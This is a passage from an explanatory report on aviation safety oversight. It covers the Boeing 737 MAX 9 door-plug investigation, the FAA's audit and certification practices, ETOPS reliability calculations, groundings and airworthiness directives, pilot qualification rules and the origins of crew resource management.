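Investigators never established who opened or closed the plug. Boeing kept security video for only 30 days, and none of the workers who gave statements said they knew. Only the 24-member door team was supposed to do this work. Its most experienced member, who usually handled plugs, was on leave on both days, and nobody from the team was on duty when the plug was closed.

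The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight more than any individual. The instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long and had more exceptions than directions about when to create a record. Boeing had revised it 11 times in ten years. According to one executive, whenever workers failed to follow it, the company added clarifications, which made it even more complex. Between 2018 and 2023, the instruction came up in 16 compliance cases, nine of which Boeing had disclosed itself. The FAA accepted Boeing's remedies each time.

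Boeing's workforce had also become less experienced. After the MAX grounding and the pandemic, the company hired quickly, and many of the new workers had never worked in manufacturing. Boeing did not formally assess the risk of this change. In June 2023 it began studying the removals problem under its safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards, but it had not finished the study when the plug blew out.

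It is hard to know how often workers skipped removal records. A search of Boeing's system found 62 earlier cases since 2018 in which workers had opened or removed a plug, all with proper records, but it could not find openings that nobody recorded. The inspections after the accident are better evidence. Airlines checked nearly all of the 171 MAX 9s covered by the FAA's order and found the four bolts in every aircraft they checked. Missing bolts were therefore probably rare, although unrecorded removals of other parts had been a known problem for years.

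The NTSB could not judge whether pressure to keep the production line moving had contributed. Most of the workers it interviewed did not consider the pressure excessive, but the sample was small. Investigators planned a wider survey, then abandoned it after a seven-week strike because the answers would no longer have reflected conditions in 2023.

Boeing has since simplified the instruction and trained workers to use it. Boeing and Spirit have also designed new retention devices that hold the plug down even without the bolts, and workers cannot fit the cabin wall unless the devices are engaged. The devices are a stronger remedy than better paperwork because they work even if someone forgets to make the record.

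### How the FAA chose its audits

In fiscal years 2021 to 2023, the FAA carried out more than 300 audits at Boeing's 737 and 787 factories and suppliers, though its policy required only 54. The inspector general found problems mainly in how the agency chose the audits and what it did with the results.

Managers assigned the audits, but inspectors could decide what to examine, based on their experience and on what was happening in the factory that day. A senior FAA official said new inspectors often chose processes they already knew. Inspectors seldom worked outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, so they would have been unlikely to see anyone close the Alaska plug during the second shift. The audit database recorded a process only if the inspector found something wrong with it, so the FAA could not tell which processes it had never examined or calculate how often any process failed.

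Follow-up was weak too. Boeing had to find the root cause of a problem only if the FAA classed it as systemic rather than isolated. FAA inspectors classed only three of 107 problems with inspection and testing at the 737 factory as systemic. They classed one fault in a set of work instructions as isolated even though Boeing used those instructions on every aircraft. The system for tracking corrections could not flag missed deadlines or repeated problems, so inspectors relied on spreadsheets, calendar reminders and memory.

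This helps explain how the FAA missed the pattern in the removal cases. In the year to September 2023, its audits at Renton produced 68 alleged violations, none of which referred to the removal instruction. Yet the agency had dealt with the 16 earlier cases itself, and some inspectors knew the instruction's history. Better planning would probably not have caught one unrecorded removal on one evening, but over several years it could have shown the FAA that Boeing's remedies were failing.

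The FAA had only five inspectors assigned to 737 production when the Alaska fuselage was in Renton. After the accident, the agency put more inspectors in the Boeing and Spirit factories and began hiring over 15 more.

### A limit on production

The FAA also capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, which Catchpole and Shepardson (2026), in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*, call unprecedented. Boeing had been building about 30 to 38 a month and wanted to return to its earlier rate of about 52, so the cap mainly stopped it from expanding.

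A production cap reduces the reward for rushing, though it does not correct any particular defect. Boeing's chief financial officer admitted after the accident that the company had for years prioritized moving aircraft through the factory over building them properly. The cap also gave Boeing a financial reason to satisfy the FAA. Under a new rule, an aircraft on the 737 line cannot move to its next position until workers have finished certain critical jobs, unless Boeing has assessed the risk and planned how to manage it. The Alaska aircraft had reached the last of the ten positions with its rivets still unrepaired.

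The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 and to 47 in May 2026. By September, Boeing was still struggling to hold that rate because it could not make wings fast enough, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. The cap's effect on quality is hard to isolate because Boeing also changed its training, inspections and work instructions while the cap was in force.

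Boeing needs a new assembly line in Everett, Washington, to raise 737 production to 52 a month. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported in November that the FAA had added the 737 to the Everett factory's production certificate. Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from the line.

### Who issues the last certificate

Boeing employees who act for the FAA, as members of Boeing's ODA unit, used to issue airworthiness certificates for the company's airliners. The FAA took back this power for the 737 MAX in November 2019, after the two crashes, and for the 787 in February 2022, because of production defects.

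The Alaska aircraft must therefore have received its certificate from the FAA. An independent inspector at the end of the line did not protect against this defect, because the cabin wall already hid the empty bolt holes and the records gave no reason to look behind it.

FAA officials had tried to return the power to Boeing in August 2023, the month before someone opened the plug. The official who drafted the request said that quality had steadily improved. The inspector general analysed the FAA's own 737 inspections and found that the average number of problems per aircraft had risen by 0.091 a month since December 2020, or nearly three in total. Stricter inspectors could explain some of the rise, but the figures were not evidence of improvement. The FAA also had no criteria for deciding when Boeing should get the power back. Senior officials had not approved the request when the plug blew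 out.

The managers behind the request also did not know about the FAA's open investigations into undue pressure on Boeing's unit members. The FAA had closed 14 of the 34 allegations that the inspector general reviewed, after an average of 335 days. This mattered because FAA managers considered such pressure most likely at the final inspection.

The second attempt included a trial, starting on 29 September 2025, in which the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the agency taking alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that its findings and Boeing's had been comparable over the previous eight months, and it restored Boeing's authority for all aircraft of both types from 20 July.

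Alternating weeks was a sensible design because both groups inspected aircraft from the same production lines over the same months, so a general change in quality would have affected both. If company pressure had made Boeing's inspectors overlook visible faults, they should have reported fewer than the other group. But Boeing knew whose week it was, and its inspectors may have been unusually careful during the trial. The FAA's announcement gave no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how close the two groups' findings were.

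Even if the two groups' findings matched perfectly, they would reveal little about defects from earlier on the line, because both groups could miss the same hidden fault. Serious defects are also too rare for a trial of this size to measure reliably. At 42 MAX aircraft a month, Boeing's half of eight months' production would be 168 aircraft. If inspectors could see every serious defect and found none among them, they could be 95 percent confident only that the true rate was below about 1 in 56.

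The best argument for restoring Boeing's authority is that final inspections took up FAA inspectors' time and could not catch this kind of mistake. The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time on critical stages of assembly. An inspector there might see an open door plug and ask for the removal record. That would be a better use of their time if the FAA chooses its audits well and covers the later shifts. The FAA agreed to all 16 of the inspector general's recommendations in 2024, but its target dates ran as late as March 2028, so Boeing regained its authority before the FAA was due to finish reforming its own oversight.

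## Extending and withdrawing permission to fly

An airliner's certificates determine what airlines may do with it when it enters service. The regulator can later extend that permission as the aircraft proves reliable, or restrict it when a defect comes to light. In the extreme case, the regulator grounds the type, and nobody may carry passengers in it. The clearest example of extended permission is ETOPS, the rules that let twin-engine airliners fly routes far from any airport.

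### From 60 minutes to 330

US rules once required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, calculated at their one-engine speed in still air. On the North Atlantic, twins had to fly indirect routes to stay near Iceland and Greenland, as Air & Space's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful* recounts. Most airlines instead used aircraft with three or four engines, which burned more fuel. The twin-engine Boeing 767 that TWA put on its Boston–Paris route in 1985 used about 10,000 pounds of fuel an hour, compared with 17,000 for the three-engine aircraft it replaced.

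The limit reflected the reliability of older engines. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the agency relaxed it, first to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, then to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988. The 2007 rule made longer diversions possible, and in 2011 the FAA approved the 777 for diversions of up to 330 minutes, according to Boeing (2011).

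The main test at each step is the in-flight shutdown rate, the number of engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours across the worldwide fleet with the same aircraft and engine combination. The last column of the table gives the chance that two unrelated failures stop both engines on a 10-hour flight.

| Longest diversion | First approved | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine hours | Chance of losing both engines |
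|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | 10 in 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 2.4 in 100 million |
| 330 minutes | 2011 | 0.01 | 1.1 in 100 million |

Under the FAA's *Appendix K*, a manufacturer whose engines qualify only for 120 minutes must also list the corrective actions that would lower the rate to 0.02. The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, applies the 0.01 rate to most approvals beyond 180 minutes.

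The FAA normally requires 250,000 engine hours of service before it will consider an airframe-engine combination for 120-minute diversions, and a year at 120 minutes before it will consider 180. The airline needs its own approval, with a year's experience at each stage. The aircraft's other systems must also last the diversion, so it needs at least three independent generators and cargo fire suppression that works for the longest diversion plus 15 minutes. If the engine shutdown rate later rises above the target, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and it can withdraw the approval.

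### The chance of losing both engines

A rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours gives each engine a 2 × 10⁻⁵ chance of shutting down in any hour. Two engines on a 10-hour flight run for 20 engine hours, so the chance that one of them shuts down is:

20 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ = 4 × 10⁻⁴

This is one flight in 2,500. The other engine must then keep running through a three-hour diversion, and the chance that it fails is:

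3 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ = 6 × 10⁻⁵

Multiplying the two gives 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or about one flight in 42 million. The true figure for independent failures is lower, because the calculation assumes that the first engine always fails when the aircraft is three hours from an airport.

The calculation multiplies by the shutdown rate twice, so halving the rate cuts the risk to a quarter, while doubling the diversion time only doubles the risk. The FAA could therefore allow longer diversions at each step and still have a lower calculated risk.

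All of this depends on the two failures being unrelated. Suppose that one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. The chance of losing both becomes:

4 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 4 × 10⁻⁷

That is 17 times the figure for independent failures. Shared causes become the larger risk once they account for more than 6 in 100,000 shutdowns, and a third or fourth engine gives little protection against them. In 1983 mechanics left oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011. All three stopped on a flight from Miami, and the crew restarted one just in time to get back. In 2001 an Air Transat A330 ran out of fuel over the Atlantic after a badly fitted part caused a leak in one engine and the crew unknowingly fed the leak with fuel from the other side. The pilots glided to the Azores, and everyone survived.

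The maintenance conditions for ETOPS address this risk more directly than the shutdown rate does. Mechanics must do a special check before departure. The airline must track each engine's oil consumption and condition, control which parts go into the aircraft, and verify that repairs to important systems have worked. It must also avoid assigning one mechanic to do the same job on both engines during the same visit. If that is unavoidable, a second qualified person must supervise.

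Early experience supported these precautions. In the first 13,000 or so ETOPS flights by 767s, airlines reported 25 significant events, six of them more than an hour from an airport. In three cases, maintenance faults led to oil shortages that forced crews to shut down engines. By the mid-2000s, according to the FAA, the shutdown rate was less than half that of the 1980s, while ETOPS flights had grown from under 1,000 a month to over 1,000 a day. Better engines must explain much of that improvement, since they arrived in the same years as the new maintenance rules.

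### Approving the 777 before it had flown a passenger

Boeing wanted to sell the 777 for long ocean routes without waiting two years or more. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) allowed the company to seek ETOPS approval for the aircraft without any service experience. Boeing had to show that the 777 did not have the flaws that had caused shutdowns and diversions on earlier aircraft. It also had to test the aircraft, engines and maintenance procedures extensively, and run a system for reporting and correcting problems that continued after the first deliveries.

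In 1995 the FAA approved the 777 with Pratt & Whitney engines for 180-minute ETOPS as soon as it entered service, as Aviation Week's *FAA Grants Full ETOPS To Boeing 777, United; JAA Plans 120-Minute Limit* reported. European regulators limited their airlines to 120 minutes for the first year. Norris reported that they wanted 50,000 engine hours of acceptable service before allowing 180 minutes with General Electric engines.

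Statistically, Europe's position was slightly stronger than the FAA's. To be 95 percent confident that an engine meets the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, regulators would need about 150,000 engine hours without a shutdown, far more than a test programme can provide. Even without a shutdown, the 50,000 hours Europe required would rule out only rates above 0.06, three times the limit. Europe's condition could therefore have exposed a bad engine, but not shown that an engine met the limit. The FAA relied instead on engineering evidence that Boeing had removed the known causes of failure, which is persuasive only if the new design has no important causes of its own.

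The 777's record has been good. According to Boeing, the fleet had made more than 2 million ETOPS flights by 2011. In 2008, one 777 lost thrust on both engines and landed short of the runway at Heathrow because ice had restricted the fuel supply to both, a shared cause that a low shutdown rate would not have revealed. The record justifies the decision on the 777 but does not show that the same method would work for every new aircraft.

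### From a defect report to a binding order

Regulators usually restrict an aircraft's permission to fly through an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair, modify or stop flying a type with an unsafe condition. The process often starts with a single failure. Airlines and manufacturers must report certain defects, and FAA engineers then consider whether other aircraft of the type are likely to have the same problem.

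Next they estimate the risk. For airliners they use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which combines the likelihood of the failure, the chance that it leads to an accident, the number of people it could kill and the size of the fleet. A panel of FAA managers and specialists, the Corrective Action Review Board, considers the result and recommends what to do.

Meanwhile the manufacturer works out a repair and usually publishes it as a service bulletin. Airlines do not have to follow a bulletin unless the regulator makes it compulsory. Ordinarily, the FAA publishes a proposed directive, takes comments and then issues a final version with a deadline, set as a date or a number of flights or flying hours. An airline that misses the deadline may not fly the aircraft. Airlines can use a different repair if the FAA agrees that the result is safe enough.

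When a danger is too urgent to ask for comments first, the FAA can send an emergency directive straight to owners and ask for comments afterwards. It did so on 8 November 2025, four days after the left engine and its pylon, the structure that attaches it to the wing, came off a UPS MD-11 during take-off from Louisville. The order prohibited all MD-11 flights until operators had inspected and corrected the aircraft using an FAA-approved method. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) then replaced that order and also covered the related DC-10.

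### How much evidence a grounding needs

The Louisville crash closely resembled the crash that led to the best-known grounding of the twentieth century. Regulators had very different amounts of evidence when they stopped flights in four cases.

| Aircraft | What happened | What the regulator did | Return to service |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, 1979 | An engine and pylon came off at Chicago; 273 people died | The FAA suspended the type certificate 12 days later | After five weeks |
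| 787, 2013 | Two batteries failed within nine days; nobody died | The FAA issued an emergency directive the day of the second failure | After about three months, with a redesigned battery installation |
| MD-11, 2025 | An engine and pylon came off at Louisville; everyone on board and several people on the ground died | The FAA issued an emergency directive four days later | Only after inspection and repair by an approved method |
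| A320 family, 2025 | A JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command; several people needed hospital treatment | EASA issued an emergency directive 29 days later | Within hours or days for most, with older software |

In 1979 the FAA first ordered inspections and let the DC-10 fly again, then suspended its type certificate when more damage turned up on other aircraft. Investigators found that mechanics had cracked the Chicago aircraft's pylon by removing it and the engine as one unit with a forklift. The FAA acted much sooner on the MD-11, which was developed from the DC-10, and did not wait to learn why the pylon had failed. Few airlines still flew the MD-11, and nearly all of those carried cargo, so the grounding disrupted much less traffic. In April 2026 the congressman for Louisville was still urging the FAA to make the grounding permanent (McGarvey, 2026).

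The 787 shows that a regulator can have strong evidence of a safety problem before anyone dies. Boeing had predicted that a battery would produce smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries did so before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two or more events in that time would have been about 1 in 20,000. The FAA therefore had good reason to reject the safety analysis even though nobody knew what had started the fires. Boeing was also able to design a solution without knowing the cause. It separated the battery's cells better and enclosed the battery in a steel box that vents smoke and gas outside the aircraft.

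Before EASA's order on the A320 family, Airbus had found a remedy and concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent version of its software. About 6,000 aircraft needed attention, but most only had to go back to the previous version, which took a few hours. A short grounding was a minor disruption compared with the possible harm, so EASA did not need to show that another upset was likely.

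### The directive after Lion Air

The 737 MAX is the hardest case because the FAA knew what was wrong and chose an interim remedy that depended on pilots. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, it issued an emergency directive warning that a false angle-of-attack reading could repeatedly push the nose down. The FAA listed nine possible signs and told crews to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which is one that moves without a command.

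The directive did not mention MCAS. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA had removed the name from a draft, arguing that an unfamiliar name could confuse pilots in an emergency and distract them from the procedure. Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, replied that the directive's list of signs did not help pilots identify an MCAS failure, which looked different from an ordinary runaway stabiliser. She also criticised the FAA for not requiring training. Her argument is stronger, since a procedure is useful only if the crew realises in time that it applies. Three days after the directive, Boeing described MCAS to airlines, many of which had asked for information.

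On 3 December the FAA completed a TARAM assessment of the MAX. The FAA assumed that the directive was in force and that one crew in 100 would still fail to respond correctly. It estimated that a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 fatal crashes over its life, killing more than 2,900 people, if Boeing never changed MCAS. The review board considered the assessment that month, and the FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which it expected to finish by July 2019.

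Expecting 15 crashes and leaving the aircraft in service sounds indefensible, but the estimate covered the whole future fleet for about 30 years. The FAA was accepting the risk for only a few months. A rough calculation shows how different that looks:

4,800 aircraft × 30 years ÷ 15 crashes = 9,600 aircraft-years per crash

If 300 MAX aircraft flew for eight months before the software was ready, they would accumulate 200 aircraft-years of flying, with about a 1 in 50 chance of another crash. FlightGlobal reported that FAA administrator Steve Dickson described the assessment as a way to decide how quickly to require a fix. Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's.

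A 1 in 50 chance of losing an airliner to a known defect was already high, but the bigger problem was the FAA's assumption that 99 in 100 crews would handle the failure. Of the two Lion Air crews that had faced it, only the one with a third pilot's help had survived. The directive should have improved the odds for later crews, but the FAA had little evidence that it would improve them that much. If the FAA had assumed that only half of crews would handle the failure, the same calculation would have predicted about one crash before July, and the second crash came in March.

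The FAA could have tested in a simulator how well ordinary crews followed the directive, or shown its managers results for several failure rates instead of one. It is unclear which managers saw the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee that he did not know the estimate's details. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes.

After the second crash, some FAA engineers wanted to ground the aircraft type without waiting for better flight data. One engineer estimated in a draft analysis that the risk was 13 times the agency's standard, according to Airlinerwatch (2023), but managers did not review the analysis because it lacked detailed data. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had followed its usual process but called that process outdated, CNN (2023) reported. HSToday reported that the FAA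 had not revised its risk assessment guidance for more than a decade and still lacked good data on how pilots react to unusual events. The FAA agreed to document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet.

The FAA knew the MAX had a defect and had itself estimated that more crashes would occur. It could have grounded the plane until someone showed that the two accidents were unrelated, instead of waiting for evidence of a link.

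### Smoke from a damaged engine

A slower case began in March 2023, when a bird struck the right engine of a Southwest MAX leaving Havana and smoke filled the cabin. The MAX's LEAP-1B engine has a load reduction device that protects the aircraft from violent vibration by letting certain bolts separate when damage unbalances the engine. The device can also release more than a quart of oil into the air supply. Boeing decided that the Havana event was not a safety issue.

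In December a bird strike near New Orleans set off the device on another Southwest MAX. This time the smoke entered the cockpit, and the captain could hardly see past the first officer, a few feet away. Both flights landed safely. Boeing told the FAA that the second event did not meet its criteria for a safety issue either, but changed its position three days later.

AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* describes the dispute that followed inside the FAA. The agency's accident investigators wanted every MAX operator to change its take-off procedure until a permanent fix was ready. Others objected that this would add to pilots' work at a busy moment and could create new hazards. In November 2024, the Corrective Action Review Board sided with the objectors and chose to wait for new software that will automatically close a valve in the air supply.

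The DOT Office of Inspector General's 2026 audit, *FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events in Boeing 737*, found that the board had not addressed all the investigators' concerns. The investigators had warned that the risk assessment relied too heavily on human judgement and might not be cautious enough. The inspector general had raised similar problems three years earlier, in the review of the MAX grounding.

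The board had a reasonable argument against the interim procedure, because a hurried change to every take-off could cause more harm than a rare engine failure. The long wait for software is also partly unavoidable. Boeing and the engine's maker, CFM International, had to develop and test new software, whereas Airbus could reinstall an old version on the A320. The delay in preparing pilots is much harder to justify. In June 2025, 18 months after the New Orleans flight, the NTSB's *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines* warned that crews might not know about the hazard. In 2026, the inspector general was still asking the FAA to inform them, and found that training simulators did not adequately reproduce the device's effects or the smoke. The FAA agreed to act on the recommendations.

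Boeing and CFM expected to finish the software in 2026, and airlines should have it on all affected aircraft by mid-2028, four and a half years after the New Orleans flight. US airlines had 612 MAX aircraft with these engines in May 2025, and Boeing has delivered more since. By January 2026, no one had reported the device activating again. But if activations continue at their average rate since March 2023, airlines can expect one or two more before the work is finished.

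## Qualifying pilots and training crews to work together

Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX and the FAA's directive after the Lion Air crash both depended on ordinary crews recognising a failure and responding correctly. Regulators try to make this more likely by deciding who may fly for an airline and what those pilots must practise. They also require training in how crew members share information and correct one another, because some crews have crashed after one member noticed the danger but failed to get the captain to act.

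### What regulators ask of pilots

US airline captains and first officers, or second pilots, must hold an airline transport pilot (ATP) certificate. Candidates need a minimum number of flying hours and must pass a written test and a flight test. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) requires them to take a course first, with 30 hours in the classroom and 10 in simulators. They also need a type rating, a separate qualification for the aircraft model they will fly. A first officer normally needs 1,000 hours of airline flying before becoming a captain, which stops an airline from pairing two newcomers. Airlines regularly test their pilots in simulators, which can safely reproduce an engine failure on take-off.

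Fatigue rules that took effect in 2014 require passenger airlines to give pilots at least ten hours off before each duty period, including a chance to sleep for eight hours. Captains must meet a stricter medical standard than most first officers do, and both must stop airline flying at 65.

Mental illness is harder to screen for, because doctors depend largely on what the pilot tells them, and a pilot who discloses an illness may lose the right to fly. In March 2015 a Germanwings first officer who had hidden his illness from his employer deliberately crashed an Airbus A320 in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Daleo (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Passes Aviation Mental Health Legislation* that the US Senate passed two bills in September 2026 meant to reduce the stigma around mental illness and clarify which medicines pilots may take.

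### Colgan Air Flight 3407

The rule on flying hours followed from the crash of a Colgan Air turboprop on 12 February 2009, as it approached Buffalo, New York, at night in icing conditions. The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) reports that the two pilots chatted about their careers during the descent, although the "sterile cockpit" rule bans conversation unrelated to the flight below 10,000 feet. When they requested landing data, they did not enter the keyword for icing, so the system gave them a landing speed of 118 knots instead of 138.

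The captain then reduced power, and neither pilot noticed the speed falling. At 131 knots the control column began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall. The correct response is to lower the nose, but the captain pulled the column back. The aircraft stalled, and the first officer raised the flaps without being asked, which reduced lift further. The aircraft hit a house 27 seconds after the warning began. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died.

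Both pilots had well over 1,500 hours by then, the captain 3,379 and the first officer 2,244. A 1,500-hour minimum would have delayed their hiring. Colgan hired the captain with 618 hours and the first officer with 1,470, so the captain would have had to wait much longer, while the first officer would have needed only 30 more hours.

The first officer also had little experience of winter flying. She had built most of her hours around Phoenix, Arizona, and had flown only six in real instrument conditions, where pilots cannot rely on seeing outside. Minutes before the crash, she told the captain that she had never seen icing before joining Colgan. The captain had failed four FAA flight tests over his career. Three of those failures came before he applied to Colgan, and he had reported only one of them.

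Neither pilot had slept properly. The first officer had travelled overnight from Seattle on two cargo flights and napped in the crew room at Newark. The captain had finished work the previous afternoon, but he logged into the company's computer at 3:10 a.m., and a colleague later saw him asleep in the crew room. A longer minimum rest period would not have helped much, because both had enough time off but no suitable place to sleep.

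### The 1,500-hour rule

In early 2010 the FAA asked the public whether first officers should need an ATP certificate. An FAA panel was still considering the responses when President Obama signed a new law that August, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. From August 2013, the law required first officers to meet the 1,500-hour minimum that already applied to captains.

Before then, a pilot with 190 flight hours could in theory work as an airline first officer. AOPA's *FAA considers report on air carrier flight-hour requirements* notes that airlines rarely hired anyone with so few. The law let the FAA accept fewer than 1,500 hours from pilots whose academic training would do more for safety than the missing hours. The FAA used this power to create a restricted certificate, which lets its holder work as a first officer but not as a captain.

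| Background | Minimum flying hours | Minimum age |
|---|---|---|
| Military pilot | 750 | 21 |
| Bachelor's degree in aviation | 1,000 | 21 |
| Associate degree in aviation | 1,250 | 21 |
| Any other, restricted certificate | 1,500 | 21 |
| Any, full certificate | 1,500 | 23 |

Europe relies more on the content of training. A European first officer can start with a commercial licence and about 200 hours, after passing the theory exams for the airline licence and completing a course in working as a two-pilot crew and a type rating. Europe also offers a multi-crew pilot licence, for which people train from the start for an airline cockpit. It requires at least 240 hours of training, much of it in simulators. Full airline transport privileges still require 1,500 hours. The FAA considered a similar licence in 2013 but decided there was too little evidence about its graduates.

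The FAA found almost no evidence that the hours requirement would prevent accidents. It identified 31 airline accidents in fiscal years 2001–10 that its whole package of new standards might have prevented. The first officer had fewer than 1,500 hours in only seven of them, and the FAA traced those seven to problems that the new course and the type rating would address. It therefore listed "No Identifiable Accident Benefits" for requiring first officers to hold the full certificate, which it estimated would cost $6.4 billion over 20 years. The reduced-hour routes lowered that cost by $2.3 billion. The FAA estimated that the new course and type rating would cost $313 million and bring $577 million in safety benefits.

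The same analysis contains a partial counterargument. In the three accidents where the FAA expected the package to help most, neither pilot had the experience the new rules would require, and the agency concluded that more experienced pilots would have made a difference.

### The union's case and the airlines'

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, argues that the results since 2010 show that the law has made airlines safer. In the union's article *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety*, Perkinson (2026) counts nearly 1,100 deaths in US airline accidents over the 20 years before the law and reports a 99.8 percent lower fatality rate from 2010 to 2024.

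The timing does not fit that explanation well. US passenger airlines had no fatal crash between Colgan 3407 and August 2013, when the hours requirement began to apply, so the improvement began more than four years before the requirement did. Many of the earlier deaths also had nothing to do with first officers' experience. The ValuJet cargo fire, the worn tail mechanism on Alaska Airlines Flight 261 and the fuel-tank explosion on TWA Flight 800 in 1996 together killed 428 people, about two-fifths of the union's total.

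The 2010 law also brought in better records of pilots' failed tests, new fatigue limits and safety management systems. A separate 2013 rule made airlines train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls, which addressed what happened at Buffalo much more directly. Researchers cannot use accident counts to separate the effects of these changes. For the same reason, the collision near Washington in January 2025 is not evidence that the hours requirement has failed.

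Studies of new pilots' training records measure performance in training, not safety in service. The original *Pilot Source Study* (2010) linked success in regional airlines' courses to an aviation degree and 500 to 1,000 hours of experience. A later phase found the most completions among pilots with 1,001 to 1,500 hours. *Pilot Source Study 2015* (Smith, Bjerke and colleagues, 2016) examined pilots hired after the law took effect and found that those with 1,500 hours or fewer needed less extra training, as did recent graduates.

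These results are evidence against the idea that hours alone are a good measure of readiness, but they do not mean that flying more makes a pilot worse. Since 2013, civilians with fewer than 1,500 hours have needed an aviation degree to join an airline, so almost everyone in the low-hour group has had structured training. Some pilots with many hours may also have been turned down by other airlines.

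The Regional Airline Association (RAA) plausibly attributes the pattern to the 18 months that pilots typically spend after training in small, slow aircraft in clear weather, while the skills they need for an airline fade. Instructing in light aircraft can involve procedures that differ from an airline's, even if it also develops judgement, as flight instructors might argue. The Colgan first officer had supervised hundreds of stall recoveries as an instructor, in a light aircraft where she moved the flaps herself. In Colgan's turboprop, the pilot flying was supposed to call for each flap change.

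Regional airlines also have a commercial interest in a larger supply of pilots. Black (2026), who heads the RAA, told a House committee that the pilot shortage had become a crisis after the pandemic. Ryan reports in *GAO Urges FAA To Set Timeline on Pilot Training Initiatives* that one airline withdrew regional service from 29 airports in 2022. The union has a financial interest too, since a shortage of qualified pilots tends to raise their pay.

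Airlines have had mixed success in avoiding the 1,500-hour rule. In 2022 the FAA refused to let Republic Airways hire graduates of its own academy after 750 flight hours. SkyWest won approval in 2025 to run scheduled flights with 30-seat jets under the rules for smaller operators. Bryan Bedford, who ran Republic and now heads the FAA, says he supports the 1,500-hour requirement in combination with structured training.

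The two sides have disagreed most over a course that airlines would run for pilots before hiring them. A 2023 Senate proposal would have counted the course as 250 hours. ALPA (2024) opposed this because the proposal did not define what the course would teach. In 2024 Congress ordered the FAA to set up such a course, covering automation, standard procedures, teamwork and simulator scenarios. The FAA had not issued requirements for the course by April 2026, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked it to publish a timetable.

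A course like this would address more of what went wrong at Buffalo than another few hundred hours in a light aircraft. The main reason to keep a substantial minimum number of hours is caution, because simulators and classrooms cannot reproduce every situation in which a pilot has to decide alone.

### Two crashes with working aircraft

The Colgan first officer did not challenge the captain's departures from procedure. The NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022) describes this as inconsistent with the crew resource management (CRM) training that both pilots had received. CRM teaches crews to communicate, share decisions and challenge errors. The pilots' union called Colgan's CRM training "ineffective and outdated", according to AVweb's *Colgan Blames Pilots, ALPA Cites Training*.

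Crew resource management (CRM) grew out of accidents in which a crew had the information it needed and did not use it. On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s, one from KLM and one from Pan Am, were on the same foggy runway at Tenerife, in the Canary Islands. The KLM captain, one of the airline's most senior instructors, began to open the throttles, and his first officer told him they did not yet have clearance. The first officer then obtained a route clearance, which did not permit take-off, but the captain started the take-off anyway. Two radio calls that would have warned the crew came at the same time and blocked each other. The flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft had left the runway. The captain answered emphatically that it had, and nobody questioned him further. The collision killed 583 people, more than any other aviation accident.

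On 28 December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 had a landing-gear problem near Portland, Oregon. The captain circled for about an hour while he dealt with the problem and prepared the cabin for an emergency landing. The first officer and flight engineer mentioned the falling fuel level several times but never said plainly that they had to land at once. The DC-8 ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing 10 of the 189 people on board. The NTSB recommended that airlines train captains in participative management and other crew members in assertiveness.

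### From management seminars to managing errors

NASA researchers interviewed pilots and studied accidents and confidential reports, and found the same weaknesses in leadership, communication and the division of work. In June 1979 they held a workshop for airlines in San Francisco on what they called resource management on the flight deck. United started the first comprehensive airline programme to teach it in 1981.

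United's course borrowed from corporate management seminars and asked pilots to examine their own leadership style. Some pilots dismissed such courses as charm school. Later versions dealt more with the work itself, such as briefing a colleague or dividing tasks in an emergency. "Cockpit" resource management became "crew" resource management as airlines extended it to cabin crew and others.

In the 1990s Robert Helmreich and his colleagues at the University of Texas began to base the training on the assumption that even good crews make mistakes. They taught crews to prevent errors where possible, catch the rest and limit the damage from any they missed. This approach became threat and error management. A threat is a difficulty outside the crew's control, such as bad weather, while an error is the crew's own mistake. An error that nobody catches can put the aircraft in an unsafe state. At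 Buffalo the ice was a threat, requesting landing data without the icing keyword was an error, and flying too slowly was the unsafe state, from which the crew could still have recovered.

### What crews practise

Before take-off and landing, the pilots agree on the route, the main threats and what each will do if something goes wrong. This gives the junior pilot a standard to refer to later. It is easier to say that the aircraft is below the agreed speed than to criticise the captain's flying.

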